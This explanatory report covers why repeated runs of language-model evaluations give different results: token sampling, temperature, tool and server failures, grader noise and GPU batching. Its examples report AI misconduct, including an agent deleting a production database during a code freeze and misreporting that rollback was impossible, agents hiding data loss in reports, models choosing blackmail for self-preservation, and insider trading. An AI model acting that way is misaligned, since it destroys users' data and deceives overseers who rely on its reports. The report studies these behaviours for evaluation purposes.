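# Why repeated runs of one test scenario give different results, and which differences count as a language model's behaviour

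## What can differ when the same scenario is run twice?

A language model produces text in small pieces and picks each piece partly at random. AI companies and outside evaluators study how models behave by putting them in test situations and recording, for example, whether they refuse a dangerous request or solve a programming problem. When they repeat a test without changing anything, the results often differ. A model may refuse a request in one run and comply in the next. Part of this difference arises in the model itself. The rest can come from the computers that run the model, the tools it works with or the procedure that scores the result. An overall figure such as "the model complied in 30% of runs" does not separate these sources.

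Suppose a user asks an agent, a language model that can act through software tools, to clear old test orders from a shop's database. The agent's delete command instead empties the table of live customer orders. The agent now only has to write its closing report to the user, and the evaluators want to see whether the report mentions the loss. Such mistakes also happen outside tests. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes how, in July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted an application's production database during a declared code freeze, then told the application's owner that a rollback was impossible. The platform's rollback later restored the data.

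The shop example is a *scenario*, a fixed test situation with the same instructions, tools and starting state each time. The starting state includes the emptied table and the conversation up to that moment. The model can see the delete command in the conversation, but nothing there yet shows that the command hit the wrong table. A *run* is one complete pass of the model through the scenario, from the first prompt to the end.

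### From the first token to the label

The model processes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every *token*, a word or part of a word, that could come next. Suppose the agent's message so far reads "Before I finish, I". The model might give 55% to tokens that lead towards a check of the tables and 45% to tokens that lead straight to the report. On a busy server, these probabilities may vary slightly even when the text is the same, because the arithmetic can change with the number of requests that the server processes together.

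The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times in a long run. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next probabilities, so each draw affects the later ones. Once one run has started on a check and another on the report, the model is working from different inputs, and the two runs may never converge again.

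Suppose the agent does check, by sending a query that counts the live orders. The reply comes from outside the model, so it could differ between runs even if the model's tendencies were exactly the same. In one run the database returns a count of zero, which makes the loss plain in the conversation. In another the query times out, the agent moves on, and its closing report describes a successful clean-up. Test machines can also fail in stranger ways. In one trial that Kaya and colleagues describe, every object in the database vanished, even though the task required only reading and none of the agent's database statements could have removed them. Their best explanation is that the test software restarted a busy server, which came back with an empty data set.

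Finally, the label can differ, depending on the grader, the procedure that labels a run from its *transcript*. The transcript records what the model wrote, the tools it called and what they returned. If the model's report ends with "Clean-up complete. Some additional order records were removed.", a careful reader could call that a disclosure or an evasion. A grader that is itself a language model may label this same transcript differently on two occasions, because its verdict depends on random sampling. A fixed program gives the same label every time, but it can still make systematic errors. Kaya and colleagues used such a program to compare agents' reports with the measured changes in the database. It missed some misleading reports, so they present their counts of bad reports as lower bounds.

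In this report, the *outcome* of a run is the label the grader assigns to it. In the shop scenario, the outcome is 1 if the report leaves out the loss and 0 if the report discloses it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and uses "outcome" for the final state of the environment, such as whether a flight booking exists in the database after the agent has announced one.

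A limit on the length of a run can determine its outcome. The agents in the database study had at most 15 turns. In at least 20% of the trials that caused damage, they left no usable account of it, mostly because they ran out of turns before reporting (17%). Among their written reports, at least 4% missed or denied the change. A grader that checks only for a disclosure would give the same label to a run that hit the limit and a run with a false report. An evaluator who read the combined figure as a rate of dishonesty would greatly overestimate dishonesty, and doubling the number of runs would not correct the error.

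Evaluators usually hope to learn a model's *disposition*, which here means its tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, expressed as a rate. The observed share of 1s is evidence about that rate, but it also depends on every stage just described.

### Variation within a scenario and between scenarios

Most evaluations contain many scenarios, so results also vary between scenarios. An agent might hide that it deleted a table in 30% of runs of one scenario, and hide a wrongly sent email in almost no runs of another. *Within-scenario variation* is the difference between the outcomes of repeated runs of one scenario, while variation between scenarios is the difference between their underlying rates.

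For outcomes of 0 and 1, the size of the first kind follows from the rate alone. Let *q* be the probability of a 1 in a given scenario. The average outcome is then *q*. A run labelled 1 lies 1 − *q* away from that average, and this happens with probability *q*; a run labelled 0 lies *q* away, with probability 1 − *q*. The variance, which is the average squared distance, is therefore

*q*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *q*)*q*² = *q*(1 − *q*).

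It is largest at *q* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero when the outcome is always the same.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses a standard theorem, the law of total variance, to join the two kinds. Pick a scenario at random, run it once and record the outcome. Then

total variance = variance of the scenarios' rates + average variance within a scenario.

If the scenarios have rates *q*₁ to *q*ₙ with mean *m*, the total variance, *m*(1 − *m*), is the sum of two terms. The first is the average of (*q*ᵢ − *m*)², which Wang calls data noise because it reflects which questions happened to be in the test. The second is the average of *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ), which Wang calls prediction noise.

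Two hypothetical evaluations show why it matters whether variance lies within scenarios or between them. Each has ten scenarios and an overall rate of 50%. In the first, every scenario has a 50% chance of giving 1 on each run and otherwise gives 0. In the second, five scenarios always give 1 and five always give 0. The total variance is 0.25 in both, but it lies entirely within scenarios in the first and entirely between them in the second. An evaluator who runs each scenario once cannot reliably tell the two evaluations apart. A second run of each scenario would show the difference, because about half the outcomes would change in the first evaluation and none would change in the second.

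Averaging over more runs per scenario reduces prediction noise but not data noise. For someone who cares only about the scenarios in the test, and not a larger population they came from, there is no data noise.

How the total variance divides between and within questions depends on the comparison. Wang found that the success rates of individual questions fit a U-shaped curve fairly well, with many near 0 or 1 and fewer in between. (The curve is a beta distribution with parameters *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's overall accuracy.) For a single model, this curve implies that half of the variance lies between questions and half within them.

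The balance between data noise and prediction noise changes when an evaluator measures the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the data noise cancels. But the variances from prediction noise add, because the two models' answers are drawn independently. Wang measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models and found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise. One test used MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with around 1,000 sampled answers per problem from each model. The standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise, which makes its variance less than a quarter as large.

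The gap was wider on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects. Wang compared two models during training that had started from the same checkpoint, or saved state. The standard error from data noise was about a sixth of the standard error from prediction noise. Averaging over 36 predictions would make the two about equal and cut the total standard error to about 0.24 of the original standard error from prediction noise. In this example, Wang averaged over successive training checkpoints, so the "prediction noise" probably also includes some real change in the model.

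These results do not carry over to every test. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, and an agent's choice to disclose a mistake could vary differently between runs. The split between prediction noise and data noise also depends on *temperature*, the setting that controls how evenly the software draws from the model's probabilities. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed similar. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, describes run-to-run variation on right-or-wrong questions as usually minimal, since most models answer them deterministically. That is hard to reconcile with the MATH500 figures, though it may well hold for short factual or multiple-choice questions.

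In the database study, Kaya and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and database with three random seeds, the numbers that start the random draws. Their main outcome, whether protected data was permanently lost, was the same across seeds in 94% to 96% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. About one trial in ten ended in such a loss when agents had the default permissions, and two unrelated trials with a 10% loss rate would agree 82% of the time. Even so, most of the variation must have come from differences between the tasks, models and databases, and less of it from repetition.

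### Why more runs do not reveal the source

Suppose an evaluator runs the shop scenario 1,000 times and gets 300 outcomes of 1. The estimate of *q* is 0.3, the variance of a single outcome is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the standard error of the estimate is about 1.4 percentage points. The rate is well measured, but several different situations would produce these same numbers.

A 0.3 share of 1s can arise in several ways. The agent may omit the loss in 30% of runs, with a grader that never errs. The agent may instead write the same vague sentence every time, and the grader may mark it as an omission in 30% of readings. Or the row count may time out in 30% of runs, with the agent disclosing the loss in every run where the count comes back and in no others. These causes can also combine. If the agent omits the loss in 20% of runs, and the grader catches all of these but also flags one honest report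 in eight, the share of 1s is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3.

If the runs are independent, the outcomes in all four cases have the same distribution, because the average of a variable that can only be 0 or 1 determines its whole distribution, including its variance. More runs narrow the error bar around 0.3 but add no information about where the 1s came from. To find that out, the evaluator has to hold one stage fixed while another varies, for example by grading a single transcript many times.

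The variance measured by repeating a scenario combines the effects of everything that was free to change between runs, so the names given to it can mislead. Wang's "prediction noise" sounds like a property of the model, but Wang's notation includes the agent's environment in the score, and Wang notes that prompt formatting and the method of extracting answers can add to the same term. The Stanford chapter derives the same quantity, the average of *q*(1 − *q*), but calls it the residual and describes it in a table as "grading noise". The formula gives no reason to prefer either label.

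### Consistency in current models

Even the best models answer some easy questions correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google released in November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, and the best single result was 92.4%.

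Any score falls when a model has to succeed on every run. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs passes three out of three only about 42% of the time. The drop in *Humanity's First Exam* is harder to interpret, because the stricter score combines repeated tries with altered questions. The questions come in families of four, made up of a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

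The 85.8% average is not enough to tell how much of the shortfall would remain if every question kept its exact wording. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would pass only 61% of the families. The leaders did far better than that, so their errors must cluster in certain questions or families. A model that never changed its answer to a given question and always failed 3% of the questions, each in a different family, would pass 88% of the families. That is close to the reported average, with no variation between runs. The leaders were probably not like this, since Kelly and colleagues also report that all five could solve every family when they needed to succeed only once in four tries.

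Kelly and colleagues kept to questions with a single reply and no tools, so that the figure would reflect the model and not the software around it. This removes most of the variation that comes from the environment. They also chose seed questions on which at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries, so the set contains more unstable questions than a random sample of easy ones would.

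In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of repetition and rewording separately. They offered models a choice between a sure payment and a gamble with even odds of 20 units of play money or nothing. They varied the sure payment, presented each version 50 times, and estimated the amount at which a model was indifferent between the two options. They use "sampling stability" for how much this amount varies when the prompt stays the same, and "perturbation stability" for how much it shifts when details that should not matter change. Under an unchanged prompt, the standard deviation was below 0.04 units for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and 0.31 for Claude Opus 5. Changing how the choices were presented or the answers collected moved Claude Opus 5's indifference point by between 0.43 and 1.46 units. These shifts are the largest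 differences between versions, while 0.31 is a standard deviation, so their ratio means little. But the four models differed widely in how much their results varied under an unchanged prompt, even though all of them ran at the same temperature.

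## How does sampling temperature change what a model does?

Testers can often control the random part of a model's output directly, by setting the temperature. Before each token, the model computes a score called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

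*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where the sum runs over all tokens. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the likeliest token takes more of the probability. A high temperature narrows them.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "refuse" with a logit of 1 and "comply" with a logit of 0. At temperature *T*, the probability of "comply" is 1/(1 + exp(1/*T*)). At *T* = 1 this is 1/(1 + 2.72), or about 0.27. At *T* = 0.5 it is 1/(1 + 7.39), or about 0.12. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the most likely token (*greedy decoding*), which gives "comply" a probability of 0.

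If this one token determines what the model does, these probabilities are also its compliance rates. As the temperature drops, the variance of a single outcome, *q*(1 − *q*), falls from about 0.20 to 0.10 to 0, which is why temperature 0 appeals to testers who want repeatable results. But the compliance rate also falls, from 27% to 12% to 0. A tester who wants a more precise estimate of the rate at *T* = 1 needs more runs at *T* = 1, because runs at *T* = 0 estimate a different rate.

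The same temperature can also affect two models differently. If a second model has a logit gap of 2, its compliance rate at *T* = 1 is 12%, the same as the first model's at *T* = 0.5.

Other settings can remove a behaviour even when the temperature is above 0. With nucleus sampling, or top-p, the software keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. In the first example, "refuse" has a probability of 92% at *T* = 0.4, so with a top-p of 0.9 the software would discard "comply".

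### The likeliest token and the likeliest behaviour

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, but it can produce a behaviour that the model shows in only a minority of sampled runs. One reason is that some behaviours nearly always begin with the same words, while others have many possible openings. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that 87 of 91 greedy refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, began "I'm sorry, but I". If such an opening had a probability of 40% and three different helpful openings had 20% each, greedy decoding would always produce a refusal, but at *T* = 1 the model would comply in 60% of runs.

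The same can happen over several steps. In the shop scenario, the agent's next token has a 55% chance of leading to a check of the tables and a 45% chance of leading straight to the report. Suppose that after a check, one more token decides whether the report discloses the loss, with a 60% chance that it does, and that an agent that skips the check never discloses the loss. With greedy decoding, the agent checks the tables and discloses the loss every time. At *T* = 1, it discloses the loss in only 0.55 × 0.6 = 33% of runs.

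### Resampling from inside a run

Researchers can look for such turning points by cutting a transcript at a chosen place and letting the model continue from there many times. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5, a now very old OpenAI model. They took one response to each question and tried replacing each token with every alternative that had a probability of at least 5%. They generated 30 continuations from each replacement, then weighted the final answers by the token probabilities to estimate how likely each answer was from every position in the text.

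The correct answer to one question was the American actress Robin Tunney, and early in the greedy response this was also the most likely final answer. At token 34 the response named Mia Sara, and from then on the model was almost certain to give that wrong answer. In a physics question, the correct answer was 8.9. When the model stated its result, the digit 9 had a probability of 54% and 8 had 29%, so greedy decoding picks the 9 and writes 9.8.

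A statistical test found at least one abrupt change of this kind in 27% to 43% of responses on the mathematics and question-answering tasks, but none in the responses to simple coin-flip puzzles.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used resampling to study misbehaviour in a scenario where a model can blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to protect itself. They took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act. For each sentence of the reasoning, they kept the text before it and generated the rest 100 times at *T* = 0.7. They then compared how the runs ended with and without that sentence's content. Models often return to a removed idea, so the researchers kept resampling until it no longer came back.

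Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that laid out a plan mattered more, so the motive a model states in a transcript can be a poor guide to what led to the outcome. All the original runs ended in blackmail, so the experiment examines how the models arrived at that choice in those runs. It does not estimate how often they would choose blackmail from the start of the scenario.

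Some influences build up slowly instead of acting at one point. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They had the model continue from the opening sentences of its reasoning, with the hint removed from the question. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and this rate usually rose without a sudden jump.

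Both kinds of experiment need a temperature above 0. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), every continuation from the same point would be identical, apart from the effects of small numerical differences.

### How far the average can move

*Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) tested six models in a scenario where the model can break insider trading laws. Models from DeepSeek and Qwen broke these laws in about 3% to 5% of runs at temperature 0 and about 30% to 50% at 0.7, with the steepest rise below 0.3. A Mistral model broke them often at temperature 0 and less often as the temperature rose. Claude and GPT models had rates near zero at every temperature tested.

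The softmax formula can produce all of these patterns. Suppose that "refuse" leads "comply" by 0.1. The compliance rate is 0 at *T* = 0 but 42% at *T* = 0.3, like the sharp early rise for DeepSeek and Qwen. If "comply" leads by 0.1 instead, the model complies every time at *T* = 0 and less often at higher temperatures, as the Mistral model did. If "refuse" leads by 10, the compliance rate is below 0.01% even at *T* = 1. Real decisions involve many tokens, so this is only a sketch, but it shows why results at *T* = 0 can exaggerate the difference between two models when both are close to a tie between refusing and complying.

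Temperature can change success rates as well. *Scrouting* (2026) describes an agent that searches a software project for the files relevant to a task. On 450 tasks, it found the right files at a rate of 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.31 with a single sampled run at *T* = 0.9. The rate rose because the agent returned an answer in 72% of tasks with sampling, compared with 21% with greedy decoding, which outweighed a modest drop in the quality of its answers. In a study of 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench, one agent solved 20.4% of problems at *T* = 0 and 31.4% at *T* = 1.

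In *NovelAPIBench* (2026), a test of whether models can use unfamiliar programming interfaces, fewer answers passed at *T* = 0.8 than with greedy decoding. The experiment compared five conditions that differed in how much information the model received about the interface, and their ranking stayed the same. A change of temperature can therefore alter success rates without changing how the conditions rank.

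### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, examined how often repeated runs disagree by putting 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. A request counted as flipped if its runs did not all receive the same label.

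Share of requests that flipped across five seeds:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| *T* = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| *T* = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| *T* = 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Compliance does not necessarily rise with the number of flips. Larsen reports that the compliance rate was lowest at *T* = 1 (3.0%), possibly because some responses at that temperature were too incoherent to be helpful.

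The study's headline figure is higher than any mean in the table: on average, 24.9% of requests flipped across all 20 runs. This figure pools the four temperatures, so it includes requests where the model gives one answer consistently at *T* = 0 and another consistently at *T* = 1. It also rises simply because there are more runs. If a model departs from its usual label in a fraction *e* of independent runs, the chance of seeing at least one flip in *n* runs is about

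1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* = 5%, the chance that a request ever flips is 23% for five runs, 64% for 20 and 99% for 100. The share of requests that ever flip therefore means little without the number of runs. The chance that two randomly chosen runs disagree does not depend on the number of runs. For outcomes of 0 and 1, it equals 2*q*(1 − *q*), twice the within-scenario variance.

The share of requests that flipped also depends on how responses are labelled. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, it fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. More than half of the flipped requests had therefore only moved between refusal and partial compliance. Llama 3.1 8B was least stable on requests for copyrighted text. For 89% of these 112 requests, the most common label covered fewer than 80% of the runs, compared with 22% of requests about hacking.

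Some flips came from the grader, Haiku. At *T* = 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response with all five seeds for 154 requests, but Haiku gave mixed labels to nine of them. At least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at that temperature were therefore measurement errors. If Haiku were equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would produce about 51 flips by itself, although requests with identical responses may not be typical. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same check found mixed labels on only one of 643 requests. Larsen could not run the check for the other two models.

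Qwen 2.5's flips rose with temperature, from 9.2% to 22.8%. A constant amount of grader noise could not explain this rise, but responses at higher temperatures may be harder to label. A second grader, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Haiku on 89.1% of the labels for two of the models. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62.

Larsen also measured how often a single run matched the majority label of five runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, it matched for 98.7% of requests at *T* = 0 and 90.3% at *T* = 1. The single run was one of the five, which raises the agreement. The majority label also counts a request as refused when the model complies in one run out of five, which hides the rate that an evaluator may care about most. Better agreement at *T* = 0 does not make a test there more accurate for people who will use the model at *T* = 1.

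### Up to 100 runs of the same prompt

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrowed an approach from engineering, where manufacturers test a part repeatedly under stress to estimate how often it fails. Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST) repeats the same prompt many times to estimate the probability of failure per run. The main experiment tested four models on about 90 safety prompts, with 100 runs per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. A response counted as a failure if it was harmful, did not clearly refuse a harmful request, or was gibberish.

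For three of the models, the failure rate changed little with temperature. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, it fell from about 8% at *T* = 0 to about 3% at *T* = 0.8. At *T* = 0, 6.1% of responses were gibberish and only 1.7% were harmful or lacked a clear refusal, so most of the improvement must have come from fewer gibberish responses. An evaluator who saw only the overall failure rate might wrongly conclude that a higher temperature made the model much better at refusing.

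In a separate calibration test with Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at *T* = 0 to 7.6% at *T* = 1. Broadwater takes the failures at *T* = 0 as a sign of randomness, but the average would also be 5.5% if the same 5.5% of prompts failed on every run.

The main argument for APST is that it exposes differences that shorter tests miss, but the number of runs cannot explain the contrast between its results and those of a shorter test. With three runs per prompt at *T* = 0, Gemma 3N and GPT-OSS had nearly the same safety scores, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 runs per prompt, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. The short test scored a safe response as 1, a response without a clear refusal as 0.5 and any other failure as 0. The same scoring applied to the long test's labels gives averages of about 0.88 for Gemma 3N and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Three independent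 runs per prompt would estimate these averages with a standard error of at most about 0.02, so something else, perhaps the grading, must have differed between the two tests.

More runs help find prompts that fail only occasionally. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 97% chance of passing three runs in a row and a 37% chance of passing 100.

### Behaviours that greedy decoding misses

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that safety tests at *T* = 0 give false reassurance. If the greedy response to a prompt is harmless, the test records a risk of zero. Suppose that a sampled response to the same prompt is harmful with probability *q*. The chance of at least one harmful response in *k* independent samples is

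1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

If a problem appears in a sampled response with probability *q* = 0.01, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* = 16 independent samples is about 15%. Repeating the test at *T* = 0 would not reveal the problem, because it would keep returning the greedy response, which does not show it.

The argument is strongest where someone can keep regenerating an answer until a harmful one appears. Joshi and colleagues go further and conclude that greedy tests systematically underestimate risk. For a single response, a greedy test can understate or overstate the risk. A test at *T* = 0 overstates it when the greedy response is the harmful one, as it probably was for the Mistral model in the insider trading scenario. Some of the figures in *Stochastic CHAOS* are simulated, so we cannot tell from them how large the effect is in practice.

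In Larsen's data, there were 454 combinations of model and request in which the model complied at least once in 20 runs. For these combinations, the median expected number of attempts needed to get a compliant answer was two. This median leaves out most requests with very low compliance rates, since a request with a 1% rate has an 82% chance of producing no compliant answer in 20 runs.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding*, however, offers some evidence that high temperatures rarely turn harmless answers into harmful ones. Among prompts whose greedy response was harmless and not a refusal, only 0.72% to 1.40% of samples were harmful, depending on the model, even at the very high temperature of 2. This finding does not cover prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding, which include the most dangerous requests. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, internal features associated with refusal were active less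 often in the first few tokens at *T* = 2 than at *T* = 1.

Very rare behaviours are expensive to find by sampling. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Importance sampling can reduce this cost. The tester draws responses from an altered distribution *r* in which the behaviour is common, and gives each response *y* that shows it the weight *p*(*y*)/*r*(*y*), where *p* is the original model's distribution. Responses without the behaviour count as zero. The average over all *n* responses estimates the behaviour's original probability:

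*q* ≈ (1/*n*) Σ 1[*y* shows the behaviour] · *p*(*y*)/*r*(*y*).

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) develops this line of work for agents, to estimate the probability of a rare event for one fixed input. Because *p* depends on the temperature, the estimate holds only for the temperature at which the tester computed *p*.

Researchers can also forecast rare behaviour from a smaller test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers sampled responses to each query repeatedly to measure the probability of a behaviour. They then used extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict how the risk grows as the number of queries approaches the scale of real use.

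Estimates of rare behaviour can also reflect different sources of randomness. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts from a given distribution lead to extreme responses, such as excessively long ones. The experiments used greedy decoding for ten open models but the providers' default sampling for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimated probability therefore reflects the choice of prompt for the open models, but both the prompt and the random draw of tokens for the other two, so a difference between the groups could come partly from the decoding settings.

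### Models that restrict the temperature

Some models do not let the tester set the temperature to 0. Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) report in *Beyond Unit Tests* that GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini required a temperature of at least 1, while the older GPT-4.1 allowed 0. They used these models to grade the homework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1 gave 65.2% of the students the same total score every time, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.

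Hajizada and colleagues link the difference between the two models to temperature. That is plausible, but the models also differ in many other ways, and the comparison did not include GPT-4.1 at *T* = 1. Running both models at that temperature would remove the difference in settings, though each would then need repeated runs to measure its rates.

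## Why do results still differ at temperature 0?

At temperature 0, repeated runs of one prompt should be identical, but often they are not. In Larsen's refusal tests at *T* = 0, up to 12% of requests to a model got different labels across runs, and grader noise probably explains only part of that. Sampling at this setting involves no random draw, so the remaining variation must come from the numbers the model computes.

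### From rounding to other people's requests

A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000. The same thing happens with the next two numbers, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 1000 (rounded from 1004) and 8, and their sum of 1008 rounds to 1010. The exact answer is 1012. Both procedures are legitimate, but they give different totals.

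Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is slightly more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and it does so again after adding 0.0027. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

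To compute the probabilities for one token, a model calculates an enormous number of sums, many with thousands of terms. This usually happens on a GPU, a chip with many cores that calculate at the same time. Low-level routines called *kernels* divide the sums among the cores. When the server is processing a large batch of requests, there is enough work for each core to calculate whole sums. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum into parts, gives them to different cores and combines the partial results. This changes the order of addition, just as adding in pairs instead of left to right does. In matrix multiplication, the software may also choose a different chip instruction for a small batch, and that instruction has its own internal order of addition.

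The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Horace He gave this explanation in September 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Someone who knew every request on the server could in principle predict each answer exactly, but the differences look random to a single user, who cannot see the other requests. The content of other people's requests does not leak into the answer. The effect also occurs on servers that use chips other than GPUs, since they group requests into batches too.

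An answer can change even if the server handles only one request at a time. Servers often save intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins the same way. The model then has fewer tokens to process at once, which can change how the kernels split their sums. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this effect with requests sent one by one, to rule out batching as a cause. The effect matters when repeating a scenario because the first run may start without saved results while later runs reuse them.

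### Why threads are rarely to blame

Another common explanation also involves rounding, but attributes the randomness to timing inside the GPU. A GPU runs thousands of small processes, or threads, in parallel. If a kernel added each thread's result to the total as soon as it arrived, the order of addition, and therefore the rounding, would depend on which thread finished first. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes.

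However, a typical language model usually generates text without *atomic adds*, which are operations that add results in order of arrival. Its kernels can instead split a sum into parts and combine them in a set order, with little loss of speed. In a simple test, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports a similar test on whole models. Repeated computations matched to the last bit when the chip type, software, number format and number of GPUs sharing the model all stayed the same. Adding other requests to the batch generally changed the numbers, but for inputs of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size did not affect the numbers computed while processing the prompt.

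Thread order does matter in some kernels. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that when a computation was immediately repeated on Nvidia's GH200 hardware, the results matched exactly at only 30% of token positions. The paper traced the problem to one attention routine in Nvidia's cuDNN library. Switching that routine off made every position match and did not slow the model. vLLM, a widely used open-source program that runs language models on servers, describes another case in its documentation page *Batch Invariance*. For models with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, one step normally uses atomic adds.

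### A thousand answers to one prompt

To measure the effect of batching, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must therefore have separated later. Queens is part of New York City, so a grader checking Feynman's birthplace should accept either answer. The number of distinct texts is a poor measure of how often a model's behaviour changes.

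Thinking Machines Lab then repeated the test with *batch-invariant kernels*, which compute the same numbers for a request whatever else is in the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. Only the kernels had changed, so this is strong evidence that batching caused the differences. Getting the same answer every time does not make that answer more typical of the model than the other 79.

A batch-invariant kernel keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size. This is hardest in *attention*, the part of a model that combines information from all the earlier tokens. With 1,000 earlier tokens, a standard kernel might split them into four parts of 250 when many cores are free and two parts of 500 when few are. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the part size, here at 256 tokens, so it always uses three parts of 256 and one of 232.

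The fixed order is slower because the kernel can no longer adapt to the number of free cores. In a separate test with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, standard vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds.

### Near-ties

Rounding errors are small, so they can change the greedy choice only where two tokens are almost equally likely. Suppose the logit of "refuse" is 0.001 higher than that of "comply", and a change in batch size then moves the gap by 0.002, which puts "comply" ahead by 0.001. At *T* = 0, the compliance rate jumps from 0 to 100%. At *T* = 1, the probability of "comply" rises from

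1/(1 + exp(0.001)) = 0.49975 to 1/(1 + exp(−0.001)) = 0.50025,

a difference of 0.0005. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a small change, an evaluator would need more than 15 million runs at each batch size.

More generally, when there are two possible tokens and rounding moves the logit gap by δ, the probability at temperature *T* changes by at most

δ/(4*T*).

With δ = 0.002, this limit is 0.0005 at *T* = 1 and 0.005 at *T* = 0.1. It grows without bound as *T* approaches 0, so it no longer rules out a complete reversal.

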